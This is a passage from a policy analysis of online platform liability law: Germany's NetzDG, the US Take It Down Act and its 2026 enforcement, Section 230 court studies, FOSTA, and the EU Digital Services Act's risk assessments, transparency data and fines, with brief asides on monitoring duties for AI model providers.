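Neither study can answer this, because neither group of researchers saw the deleted tweets. Toxicity scores also do not measure illegality. "I don't like refugees" is rude but lawful, and if Twitter had deleted thousands of such tweets, the results would have looked like a success. The German government's September 2020 evaluation of the law was broadly positive, but Andres and Slivko note that it lacked the data to judge whether platforms had made the right decisions.

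Counting deletions under Germany's NetzDG would not show whether its deadlines and fines reduced harm. Companies typically checked a reported post against their own rules first and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. They checked only the remaining posts against German criminal law, and blocked the illegal ones only in Germany. A lawful post reported under NetzDG could therefore be deleted for breaking a company's rules, which may be stricter than the law.

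Indirect evidence suggests that the law did not silence debate on a large scale. The most toxic users did not tweet less after the law, and the number of their surviving tweets about refugees rose. Jiménez Durán and colleagues saw no surge in complaints about censorship, although toxic users did mention "freedom of speech" more often. They also estimate that the number of people using the regulated platforms in Germany rose by about 8% relative to unregulated sites and other countries. This evidence would not reveal over-removal that affected only a few people or opinions. Two of the three researchers, Müller and Schwarz, later warned in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025) that removing posts may distort online speech, and they recommended clear, narrow rules based on existing law.

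### The Take It Down Act

A US federal law, the Take It Down Act, now covers the kind of images that X ignored in the audit. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. According to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* (2026), the law's criminal ban on knowingly publishing intimate images without consent took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for their own duties.

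Those duties apply to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). They cover real pictures and "digital forgeries", which include images made or altered with AI. Each platform must offer a clear way to request removal. For example, Playboy's request page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, asks for a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent to its publication, and contact details.

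The platform has 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows about. The rule on copies addresses the problem with duplicates that Qiwei and colleagues encountered on X. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. A platform that fails to comply can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to FTC guidance (2026).

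A platform that ignores a valid request under the Take It Down Act breaks the law, whereas a host that ignores a copyright notice only loses its safe harbor. The Act's removal duty therefore does not weaken when courts narrow liability, as the Supreme Court did in *Cox*.

The penalty also gives hosts a reason to grant doubtful requests. In the earlier invented example, a post is worth $5 to the host. If the host expected a fine every time it refused a valid request, it would gain from keeping the post only if the chance that the request was valid was below about 1 in 10,600. If it expected the FTC to pursue one violation in a hundred, the threshold would be about 1 in 106. Removal is the safer choice for a doubtful request in both cases. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports free-speech advocates' warnings that people will misuse the 48-hour rule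 to censor others. Germany avoided this pressure to remove posts by not fining individual mistakes, but that also gave its platforms less reason to get each case right.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that do not comply. Its chairman had sent reminders the week before to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X. The day after enforcement began, the agency sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. It did not name the 12 companies publicly. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the FTC's letters accused them of offering no way to request removal.

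As that accusation shows, the Act's platform duty concerns what happens after someone has published a harmful image, even when the platform is a nudify site that made it. Such a site could add a request form, honor every request within 48 hours and meet the duty while still generating new images. The letters also recommended home page notices, a tracking number for each request and sharing information between platforms to limit an image's spread, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

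Prosecutors have gone further than the FTC. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law, calls these the first domain seizures under the Act. In September the first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received a 15-year sentence, which covered cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse as well as the new offense of publishing digital forgeries.

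The FTC does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine against a platform under the Act. It was still inviting complaints in late September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The lack of announced cases in the first few months could mean that platforms are complying or that the agency is still investigating. Repeating the X audit would help distinguish these explanations, since the same nudity reports should now lead to removal within two days.

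### Did deepfake activity move elsewhere?

Even full compliance by the large platforms would not help victims much if the images moved to sites that ignore the law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for such a shift after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down because a "critical service provider" had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the bill caused the shutdown.

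From November 2024 to September 2025, the researchers also tracked the anonymous forum 4chan and two sites they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. They again used synthetic controls, this time built from sections of the same site. For each section with deepfakes, they combined other pornographic sections into a mix that had followed the same trend before 28 April, then used the mix to estimate what would have happened without the two events.

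To judge whether a gap was unusual, the study repeated the calculation for the ordinary sections, as if the events had targeted them. A section that ranks first diverged the most from its estimate, relative to how closely the two had matched before.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap from the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
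| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The sections most closely tied to deepfakes grew, and the researchers found no sign that any of the three sites was taking images down. They read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, and 86.1% contained a request for a deepfake. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

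Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mostly shifted activity from one site to another. The growth is well documented, but its cause is less certain. On Website A, posts began to pull away in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around a compliance deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April, and ranking first among only ten sections could easily be luck. AI image tools were also spreading quickly in 2025, which could have increased activity in the deepfake sections regardless of what Congress did, and a comparison with ordinary pornography would not remove that trend. The researchers did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to the other sites, so they inferred the shift from the timing.

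The study also cannot show whether the 48-hour rule works, because its data end on 30 September 2025, almost eight months before the Act required platforms to remove anything. The data cover the first months of the criminal ban and the loss of one large site. The results do count against the hope that passing a new law would be enough to deter people.

NetzDG applied to companies that served a broad public and carried relatively few hateful posts. These companies changed their behavior although the authorities almost never fined them. A forum with a deepfake section attracts users because it hosts the material, so a removal request form or a distant regulator gives its owners little reason to change. Model providers differ in the same way. A large company that sells API access has paying customers and a reputation to protect, while a nudify service earns its money from misuse. A monitoring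 duty would probably change the large company's conduct more than the nudify service's, and people who misuse the large company's models could switch to such a service. Regulators who counted misuse only at the large providers would then record a fall even if the total had stayed the same.

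## What did broad immunity achieve?

Congress passed Section 230 so that a platform could delete some offensive posts without becoming liable for the rest, as Prodigy had in 1995. Defenders of the law say it also ends weak lawsuits before they become expensive and made websites that carry other people's words a safer investment. Critics reply that it protects platforms that ignore serious harm as fully as those that try to prevent it. Court records allow a fairly good test of the claim about lawsuits, but the evidence on moderation and investment is much weaker.

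### Did platforms moderate more?

The law removed the penalty for moderating but gave platforms no new reason to moderate, because it protects a site that deliberately leaves abuse up as much as one that deletes it within the hour. *26 Words*, a University of Chicago undergraduate thesis (Zaher, 2021), reviews the work of the scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, who would deny the immunity to sites that encourage destructive abuse or know that people mainly use them for it.

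The most direct evidence is the audit in which X granted every copyright report but removed nothing reported as non-consensual nudity. At least on that platform, immunity coincided with inaction on the nudity reports.

Platforms sometimes remove material they could lawfully keep. Ardia (2010), in *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*, looked for the disputed content from 140 Section 230 cases and found that 55% of it was gone by mid-2009. Defendants had taken it down voluntarily in more than a quarter of those cases, while other websites had closed. People who go to court are unusually persistent, though, so these figures may overstate what an ordinary complaint achieves.

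### What happened in court

Ardia's main study covered 184 federal and state decisions from February 1996 to September 2009. About half involved defamation or similar claims, and most of the defendants hosted other people's content. Later, the Internet Association (2020), a trade group for internet companies, reviewed 516 cases from two decades, and Zaher drew a random sample of federal decisions from 2010 to 2020.

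| Count | Decisions or cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ardia, all decisions | 184 | Section 230 blocked at least one claim in about 60% |
| Ardia, without decisions that never reached Section 230 | Not stated | Section 230 blocked at least one claim in 76.9% |
| Internet Association | 516 | Section 230 was the main ground for 42% of decisions |
| Zaher | 140 | The court granted immunity in 79.3% |

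Zaher compares her 79.3% with Ardia's 60% and concludes that courts granted immunity much more often after 2010. Most of that increase probably comes from how the two studies counted cases. Zaher left out decisions that did not address Section 230 or mentioned it only in passing, while Ardia's 60% includes cases that courts dismissed on other grounds without reaching Section 230. Without those cases, his figure is close to hers.

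The Internet Association's lower figure has a similar explanation, since judges often have several reasons to dismiss a case and may rely on only one. Eric Goldman, a law professor, also estimates in *Comments on the Internet Association’s Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases* that the group found fewer than half of the relevant cases. Goldman strongly supports Section 230, but he and the group both call for a fuller study.

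Platforms usually won, but many might have won without immunity. Ardia found that 76% of completed cases ended in dismissal on some ground. He estimated how the defendants would have done under the older common law, which held publishers liable for what they edited and distributors liable only for what they knew about. In more than half of the cases, the decision gave no sign that the defendant had edited the material or known about it. The difference between his predictions and the actual results was not statistically significant.

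That exercise probably understates the law's effect. Judges applying Section 230 had little reason to record what a defendant knew, because knowledge did not affect the outcome. The common law also gave companies much less certainty about whether they would win.

Defending a lawsuit can be expensive for a platform even when it is certain to win. In the cases Ardia studied, courts took almost a year on average to rule on a Section 230 defense. They took an average of 279 days when they accepted the defense before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions, and 521 days when they accepted it afterward. Defendants rarely recovered their legal costs. A few cases took far longer. In 2014 a test-preparation company sued the nursing forum Allnurses over its users' posts, and the forum did not win its appeal until 2020.

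The earlier example of a post worth $5 to its host shows why early dismissal matters. Suppose that one complaint in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit, which the host is certain to win. If an early dismissal costs $20,000 in legal fees, keeping the post costs the host $2 on average, so it keeps the post. If the case goes through discovery and costs $200,000, the average cost is $20, so the host removes the post. The amounts are invented, but they show how a host certain to win in court could still have a reason to delete lawful speech.

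Defenders also point out that people harmed by a post can still sue its author. Plaintiffs did so in 79 of the 140 cases, but about 41% of the decisions involved anonymous content, which makes the author harder to find. Courts had found the author liable in only 16% of the cases whose results Ardia examined, and another 20% were still pending. That is slightly higher than the 12.6% success rate in an older study of libel suits against the media, but someone libeled in a newspaper can sue both the writer and the newspaper.

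These counts omit lawsuits that people never filed because their lawyers told them Section 230 would bar their claims. Some of those claims would have been weak, and others might have come from people with serious injuries and no other defendant to sue. A high dismissal rate could occur whether the immunity mostly stops bad cases or also blocks good ones.

### Did it bring investment and new companies?

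*Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) makes the usual case for Section 230's economic benefits, which is that the law spared websites an "economically crippling duty to moderate" and so helped fuel the internet's growth in the 1990s and 2000s. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the protection matters especially to small platforms. Libraries, local newspapers, bloggers and hobby forums have all relied on the law as defendants, which fits that argument but doesn't show how many of them would have stayed offline without it.

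Growth after 1996 is weak evidence of Section 230's effect because computers were also becoming cheaper, millions of households were getting online, and investors were putting large sums into internet companies. To separate the law's effect from these trends, researchers would need to compare the companies it covered with similar ones it did not. Researchers studying Germany's NetzDG could compare German users with Austrian ones, but Section 230 took effect across the United States on a single day.

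Court records do not provide a baseline either. Ardia found only two reported decisions from before the law that addressed whether an internet company was liable for its users' harmful speech, the CompuServe and Prodigy cases. Europe, where hosts have had a conditional shield since 2000, is an imperfect comparison because its start-ups also face different languages, investors and consumer markets.

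Some studies cited in this debate measure the effects of rules other than Section 230. The economist Josh Lerner found that venture capital investment in American cloud-computing companies rose relative to Europe after a 2008 copyright ruling in favor of the cable company Cablevision. The case was about recordings that customers stored on the company's servers. Lerner's study supports the idea that investors respond to legal risk, but Section 230 does not cover copyright. Using the study to estimate how much investment Section 230 brought in means assuming that investors respond to copyright risk in the same way as to the risks Section 230 does cover.

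### FOSTA: taking part of the immunity away

In April 2018, Congress withdrew part of the immunity, the closest it has come to running an experiment on the immunity's effects. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) created an exception to Section 230 for certain sex-trafficking claims. The act also made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and let victims of the aggravated form of that crime sue for damages. If Section 230 had been the main obstacle to holding such sites responsible, many cases should have followed.

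*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that prosecutors had used the crime created by FOSTA, the 2018 law that narrowed platform immunity, only once in almost three years. One person had sought damages under the new provision, and a court dismissed the case. No victim had received restitution under it. Officials said prosecutors had rarely used the provision because it was new and they had succeeded with older statutes. From 2014 to 2020, the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled platforms in the online sex market.

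Those cases were possible because Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for buying and selling sex, on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. The GAO's count covers FOSTA's new crime and the damages claim attached to it, but not lawsuits under older trafficking laws that FOSTA's exception to Section 230 made possible.

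Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter in *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call FOSTA useless after three years. The law's aggravated offense also carries a maximum sentence of 25 years, which is longer than the maximum for some of the charges prosecutors had been using.

Websites responded faster than prosecutors did. In March 2018, before the President had signed the bill, Craigslist closed its entire personals section, including ordinary dating ads that remained lawful, because it did not want to put its other services at risk. The company dropped a whole category of speech to avoid a small chance of severe liability, much as the removal calculation for copyright would predict.

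The sex trade continued after Backpage closed. The GAO found that many operators moved their platforms overseas, while buyers and sellers scattered across other sites. Investigators then had more difficulty gathering tips and evidence because of the foreign sites, complex payment systems, and the growing use of social media. Similarly, deepfake sections on other sites grew after MrDeepfakes closed.

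Sex workers had warned that FOSTA would make them less safe. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* says studies suggest the law probably put them at greater risk, because they lost websites they used to advertise and communicate, and some had to work on the street. The New Republic reads the GAO report as support for many of those warnings. The report supports the prediction that advertising would move to the margins, but it examined law enforcement and did not measure violence against sex workers.

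According to the GAO's evidence, closing the largest marketplace may have made it harder for traffickers to find buyers, but it also scattered the market, which made traffickers harder to catch. A fall in visible advertisements or in prosecutions could therefore mean less trafficking or less detection. The GAO did not estimate how much trafficking took place before and after 2018.

Even a good estimate would leave the cause uncertain. The government seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, so sex workers would have lost the site without the law, and the two events are too close together to separate their effects. The sequence is clearer for Craigslist, which closed its personals section before the seizure.

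### Suing over design

Courts have also narrowed the immunity, without any change to its text, by separating what a platform builds from what its users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The parents objected to the product's design, which they argued encouraged dangerous driving, rather than to anyone's post.

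Lawyers now make similar arguments about social media addiction. Massachusetts sued Meta over Instagram features that allegedly exploit young users' vulnerability to compulsive use. The state also accused the company of misleading the public about how well it kept younger children off Instagram. On 10 April 2026, the state's highest court allowed the case to proceed.

According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026), Meta argued that the state was treating it as a publisher, because deciding how, when and to whom to show posts is what publishers do. The court read Section 230 more narrowly, as blocking claims that hold a company liable for publishing someone else's content, and saw the alleged harm as coming from Meta's own features.

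The disagreement is about whether a feature can cause harm apart from the posts it delivers. In a related case, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for features that allegedly caused a child's mental distress. Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

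Meta is right that an endless feed holds attention only because of the posts in it. But the same posts might do less harm if the feed ended after twenty minutes, and the company decides whether it does. If courts accept Meta's view completely, almost no design claim against a social network could succeed, but if they reject it completely, a plaintiff could recast almost any complaint about a post as one about the feature that displayed it.

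Many courts still side with the platforms. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta in a suit by two members of Myanmar's Rohingya minority, who alleged that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred against their people (internetcases' *Posts tagged with "Section 230"*). In mtcates-lab's *§ 230 Citation Network*, an unpublished dataset, platforms won five of six federal appellate decisions from 2000 to 2004 and seven of seventeen from 2020 to 2024. These figures suggest that platforms' success has declined, but there are too few cases to prove it.

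Recent rulings on monitoring are particularly hard to reconcile. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes two cases over short-term rentals that federal courts decided within two weeks of each other in 2025. In one, Clark County, Nevada, had required platforms such as Airbnb to verify and monitor listings and to deactivate some of them. The court agreed with the challengers that this duty to monitor came from Airbnb's role as a publisher and therefore implicated Section 230.

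New Orleans instead barred Airbnb from collecting a booking fee for an unregistered rental and required it to check registrations before each booking. The court upheld the rule because Airbnb could leave unlawful listings online as long as it did not profit from booking them. Goldman rejects that distinction, and the court acknowledged that removing such listings might be the easiest way for Airbnb to comply. Still, the two rulings suggest that a duty attached to a company's own transactions is more likely to be upheld than a duty to monitor what users post.

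In a third case from his roundup, *Amy v. Apple*, victims of child sexual abuse argued that Apple's failure to scan for known images of their abuse was a product defect. The court had rejected the same arguments in an earlier case, and again saw Section 230 as a problem for them. Section 230 may therefore still bar a claim that describes a failure to monitor as a design defect.

### A defense to liability, not protection from being sued

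The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 10 August 2026 concerned the timing of appeals and left those disputes open. State attorneys general, school districts and others had sued Meta over allegedly addictive and unsafe design. The trial judge allowed most of the claims to proceed but found that Section 230 placed "a fairly significant limitation" on them. Meta appealed without waiting for a trial.

Parties in federal court normally have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal. A party with a right not to face trial can appeal earlier, because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect that right. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 gives no such right. It provides a defense to liability, which a court can still honor after a trial by reversing the judgment.

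Both sides rely on a sentence in the statute that bars inconsistent state-law claims: "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed". Meta argued that the first half must protect companies from being sued, or it would add nothing to the second. The judges answered that "cause of action" might cover suits seeking court orders, while "liability" might cover penalties from state agencies. They added that statutes sometimes contain redundant language.

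On Techdirt, Mike Masnick counters by citing Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book on Section 230 and argues that Congress added the sentence late in the legislative process to prevent litigation. The Ninth Circuit had itself warned in an earlier case that websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" if courts did not resolve close cases in favor of immunity.

Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, worries less about Meta than about services with less money, which may delete lawful posts to avoid a long case. The plaintiffs can reasonably answer that allowing an immediate appeal every time a judge rejected the defense could delay thousands of claims, including sound ones. The judges also warned that defendants might use such appeals to burden their opponents.

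Under the ruling, a trial judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start. A company can also ask the judge for permission to appeal early. Meta asked for this on one group of claims and was refused. If a judge wrongly rejects a small forum's defense, the forum may now have to pay for discovery and a trial before a higher court can correct the error. In Ardia's study, higher courts reversed about one in six of the appealed rulings.

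## What have systemic-risk duties achieved?

Under Section 230, outsiders often learn how a platform handled a known danger only if a lawsuit reaches discovery. The DSA's systemic-risk duties require the largest services to assess their own risks every year, act on what they find and publish much of it, so that regulators, researchers and users can check their work without a lawsuit.

Systemic-risk duties have produced documents, although many are unreliable. There are a few examples of platforms changing their conduct, mostly after the European Commission opened a case. There is almost no evidence yet on whether the duties have reduced harm.

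### What each duty should reveal

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists the four kinds of risk that the largest platforms and search engines must consider: the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public debate, and harm to minors and public well-being. The DSA does not define "systemic risk". Critics say this leaves the meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the companies.

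| Duty | What it should reveal | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | What harm the service could cause, and how its design contributes | The Commission, then the public |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | What the company did to reduce those risks | The Commission, then the public |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | Whether the company met its duties | The company and the Commission, then the public |
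| Data access (Article 40) | What happens on the service in practice | Researchers |
| Statements of reasons (Articles 17 and 24) | Why the platform restricted a post, listing or account | The affected user, and the public through a database |
| Priority for trusted flaggers (Article 22) | Illegal content that the platform missed | The platform, with a yearly public summary |

Suppose a marketplace sells a toy with small parts that could choke a baby. The company's risk assessment should estimate how often shoppers come across such toys and whether the site's recommendations make them more visible. Its mitigation measures might include stricter checks on new sellers. An auditor paid by the company then tests whether it did both properly. Researchers can make their own estimate from the site's public data, and vetted researchers can apply for its private data.

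If the marketplace removes the listing, it must tell the seller why and file a record of the decision. If it misses the listing, a consumer group with trusted-flagger status can report it, and the marketplace must handle that report before reports from ordinary users.

The company breaks these rules if it assesses or manages the risk badly; a single dangerous toy slipping through is not enough. NetzDG's fines worked in a similar way.

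### Were the risk assessments any good?

The companies have produced their assessments every year. However, the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, found in its second annual report, from July 2026, that outsiders consistently identified risks the assessments had missed, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

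Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, is the best-documented example. It based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu also failed to properly examine whether recommendations and paid influencers could spread illegal products further.

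The Commission had an independent organization buy goods from Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Temu had seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across such products. The Commission's announcement gave no exact percentages, and the results do not describe everything on the site because the Commission chose product categories in which problems were likely to matter. Still, the results show that a modest outside test could find problems that Temu had missed in its own assessment.

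The Commission similarly criticized Meta's assessment in its preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. It called the assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence on how many such children use its services. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, takes these cases as a sign that platforms can no longer "mark their own homework".

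The law is partly to blame. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Click, Branch, Audit* that it does not specify which indicators a company should use or which rights it should examine first. They have some reason to stress this gap, since they are promoting a toolkit to fill it. But a company that picks its own measures can easily pick flattering ones, as the case against AliExpress later showed.

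Independent audits should catch such problems. EU rules require auditors to decide in advance how large an error must be to affect their conclusions, and to choose samples without interference from the company. Sekwenz and colleagues warn that auditing is expensive and hard to scale, and that without shared standards, an audit's credibility depends on the methods its auditor chooses.

There is little evidence that audits have exposed major failures. In its announcement about Temu, the Commission cited the company's own assessments, its answers to official questions, information from third parties, the test purchases, and data from customs and market authorities. It did not mention an audit. The list was not exhaustive, but the Commission would probably have mentioned an audit that had found the problem.

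### The database and the platforms' own reports

Platforms send a record of each moderation decision to the Commission's public Transparency Database "without undue delay" and publish totals in periodic reports. Since July 2025, they have all had to use the same template for the reports. Both sources describe the same decisions, so their totals should roughly agree.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared them for eight social networks in the second half of 2025. The database contained 630 million records from these companies. The table shows how many decisions seven of them made on their own initiative to enforce their own rules.

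| Platform | In the public database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None identified | 20.9 million |

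Facebook's totals in its report and the database differ by about 7%, while YouTube's report lists roughly 176 times as many decisions as the database. For Snapchat decisions that followed a complaint about illegal content, the database has the higher count, with 1,755,538 compared with 2,961 in Snapchat's report.

Some of this probably comes from labeling, since Snapchat may count an ordinary user's report as a legal complaint in one place but not the other. But labeling cannot explain all of it, because Snapchat's database records of both kinds total only about 2.4 million, compared with 19.8 million decisions in its report.

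The database records also conflict with other evidence about how much platforms automate their decisions. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports, yet labeled none of their database records as fully automated. X labeled almost all its decisions as manual, even though it made them almost instantly. X also took longer to submit its decisions to the database, with a median delay of 31 days, compared with about 18 days for TikTok and less than a day for LinkedIn and Snapchat.

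Even a figure that follows the template can mislead. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of only 0.15%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches. Both figures can be correct when violations are rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, a filter that flags nothing is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. Most requests to an AI model are harmless too, so a model provider could report high accuracy while missing nearly all misuse.

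YouTube's filters may be much better than that recall suggests. The company reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements, and the difference between the two figures could come from how it counted. Trujillo and colleagues also found an implausible figure of 47 million monthly YouTube users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents.

The study measures only the quality of the records, so a platform with poor records could still be removing the right posts. But a regulator who wanted to know how many posts YouTube removed in those six months could get two answers that differed by almost 30 million.

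### An election that left no trace in the data

The European Parliament election of June 2024 made it possible to test whether platforms act differently when they know a risk has risen. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion moderation decisions by the same eight networks from March to October 2024, comparing the months before the vote, the weeks between the vote and the choice of the Commission's president, and the months afterwards.

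The study found no meaningful change in how the platforms reported moderating content. This is surprising because the platforms' risk assessments described special preparations for the elections. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube took the most measures, and TikTok created new automated ones. Pinterest and LinkedIn did less, saying that people use their services for leisure or work and seldom look for politics there.

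The preparations may have changed little, or they may have worked in ways the database does not record. A banner that directs voters to official information, for example, restricts nobody's post and so needs no statement of reasons. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of the database may have hidden real adjustments. Since the later comparison found millions of missing or mislabeled decisions, the lack of a visible change is weak evidence that the preparations did nothing, and the database probably cannot yet show whether they did.

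Researchers could avoid these problems by collecting data from the platforms themselves, which Article 40 gives them a right to do. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that X stopped researchers from gathering its public data independently and also obstructed them when they requested it through the official procedure. This undermined research into several systemic risks.

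### Trusted flaggers

A trusted flagger is an organization that a national regulator has accredited for its expertise in a kind of illegal content, such as fraud or child abuse images. It must be independent of the platforms, and the regulator can withdraw the status if the flagger's reports are inaccurate. Under the DMCA, by contrast, careless senders can keep sending notices.

Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed people from seven of these organizations in late 2025, when 46 had the status. Accreditation could take several months. One organization said its application took six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work. After accreditation, the organizations' workload grew without additional resources, and the platforms' priorities often differed from theirs.

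The seven organizations volunteered for the study, and dissatisfied ones may have been more likely to do so. Many had only recently received trusted flagger status, so some of their difficulties may be temporary. Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview platforms or regulators. But the lack of money will probably persist, because the DSA gives flaggers priority but no funding.

Reports from trusted flaggers still lead to very few actions by platforms. According to their own reports, the eight social networks acted on about 3,500 items after reports from trusted flaggers in the second half of 2025 and about 1.15 million after legal complaints from everyone else, so trusted flaggers accounted for about 0.3% of these actions. The count for trusted flaggers is also uncertain, since YouTube reported 84 such actions but the public database contains only one.

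The system can still be useful despite a low count, because specialists may find serious material that ordinary users do not recognize as illegal. Security researchers or fraud investigators could play a similar role for AI models, but a law that gave their reports priority would have to specify who pays them. Legal scholars also worry that public authorities acting as flaggers could use their priority status on platforms to have lawful speech removed without going to court.

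### How often did platforms lose an appeal?

Under Article 21, users can challenge a platform's decision before an independent dispute body, but the ruling does not bind the platform. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, much as in the experiment by Fiala and Husovec.

European Commission figures for the first half of 2025 cover more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That figure is not an error rate for all moderation, because users mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and some bodies rule for the user by default when a platform does not supply the disputed post.

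Few people use the appeal procedure, although Facebook, Instagram and TikTok recorded more than 400 million decisions made on their own initiative in the second half of 2025. Like the DMCA's counter-notice, the appeal can correct individual mistakes but reaches only a tiny share of them.

### Fines and other enforcement

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine in December 2025, almost two years after the DSA came fully into force, and had issued three by July 2026.

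| Date | Company | Fine | Main failings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | €120 million | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements, obstacles for researchers | The Commission accepted a plan in July 2026 |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | €200 million | Inadequate risk assessment | The Commission accepted a plan in October 2026 |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million | Inadequate risk assessment and mitigation | The company had to submit a plan by 20 October 2026 |

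The case against X was about transparency and deceptive design. X sold "verified" status without meaningfully checking who the buyer was (eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for its advertising archive and researcher access, even though the Board had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026). X had six months to carry it out, and an outside auditor will check the measures (The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). X's chatbot Grok has led to separate proceedings.

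The AliExpress decision is the most informative for designing a monitoring duty because it examines how the company judged its own monitoring. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) describes the main findings. AliExpress had not checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings. It judged its moderation by a single measure that made the results look better than they were. Its own tests found fake clothing, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics that stayed online for weeks after being flagged. Sellers avoided stricter checks by putting products in the wrong category, and the company did not enforce its penalties against repeat offenders.

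AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal (DW, 2026). It said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" and its recent improvements. The company had made binding commitments in June 2025 on matters such as identifying sellers and explaining its recommendations. Jahangir reports that the Commission found these commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification.

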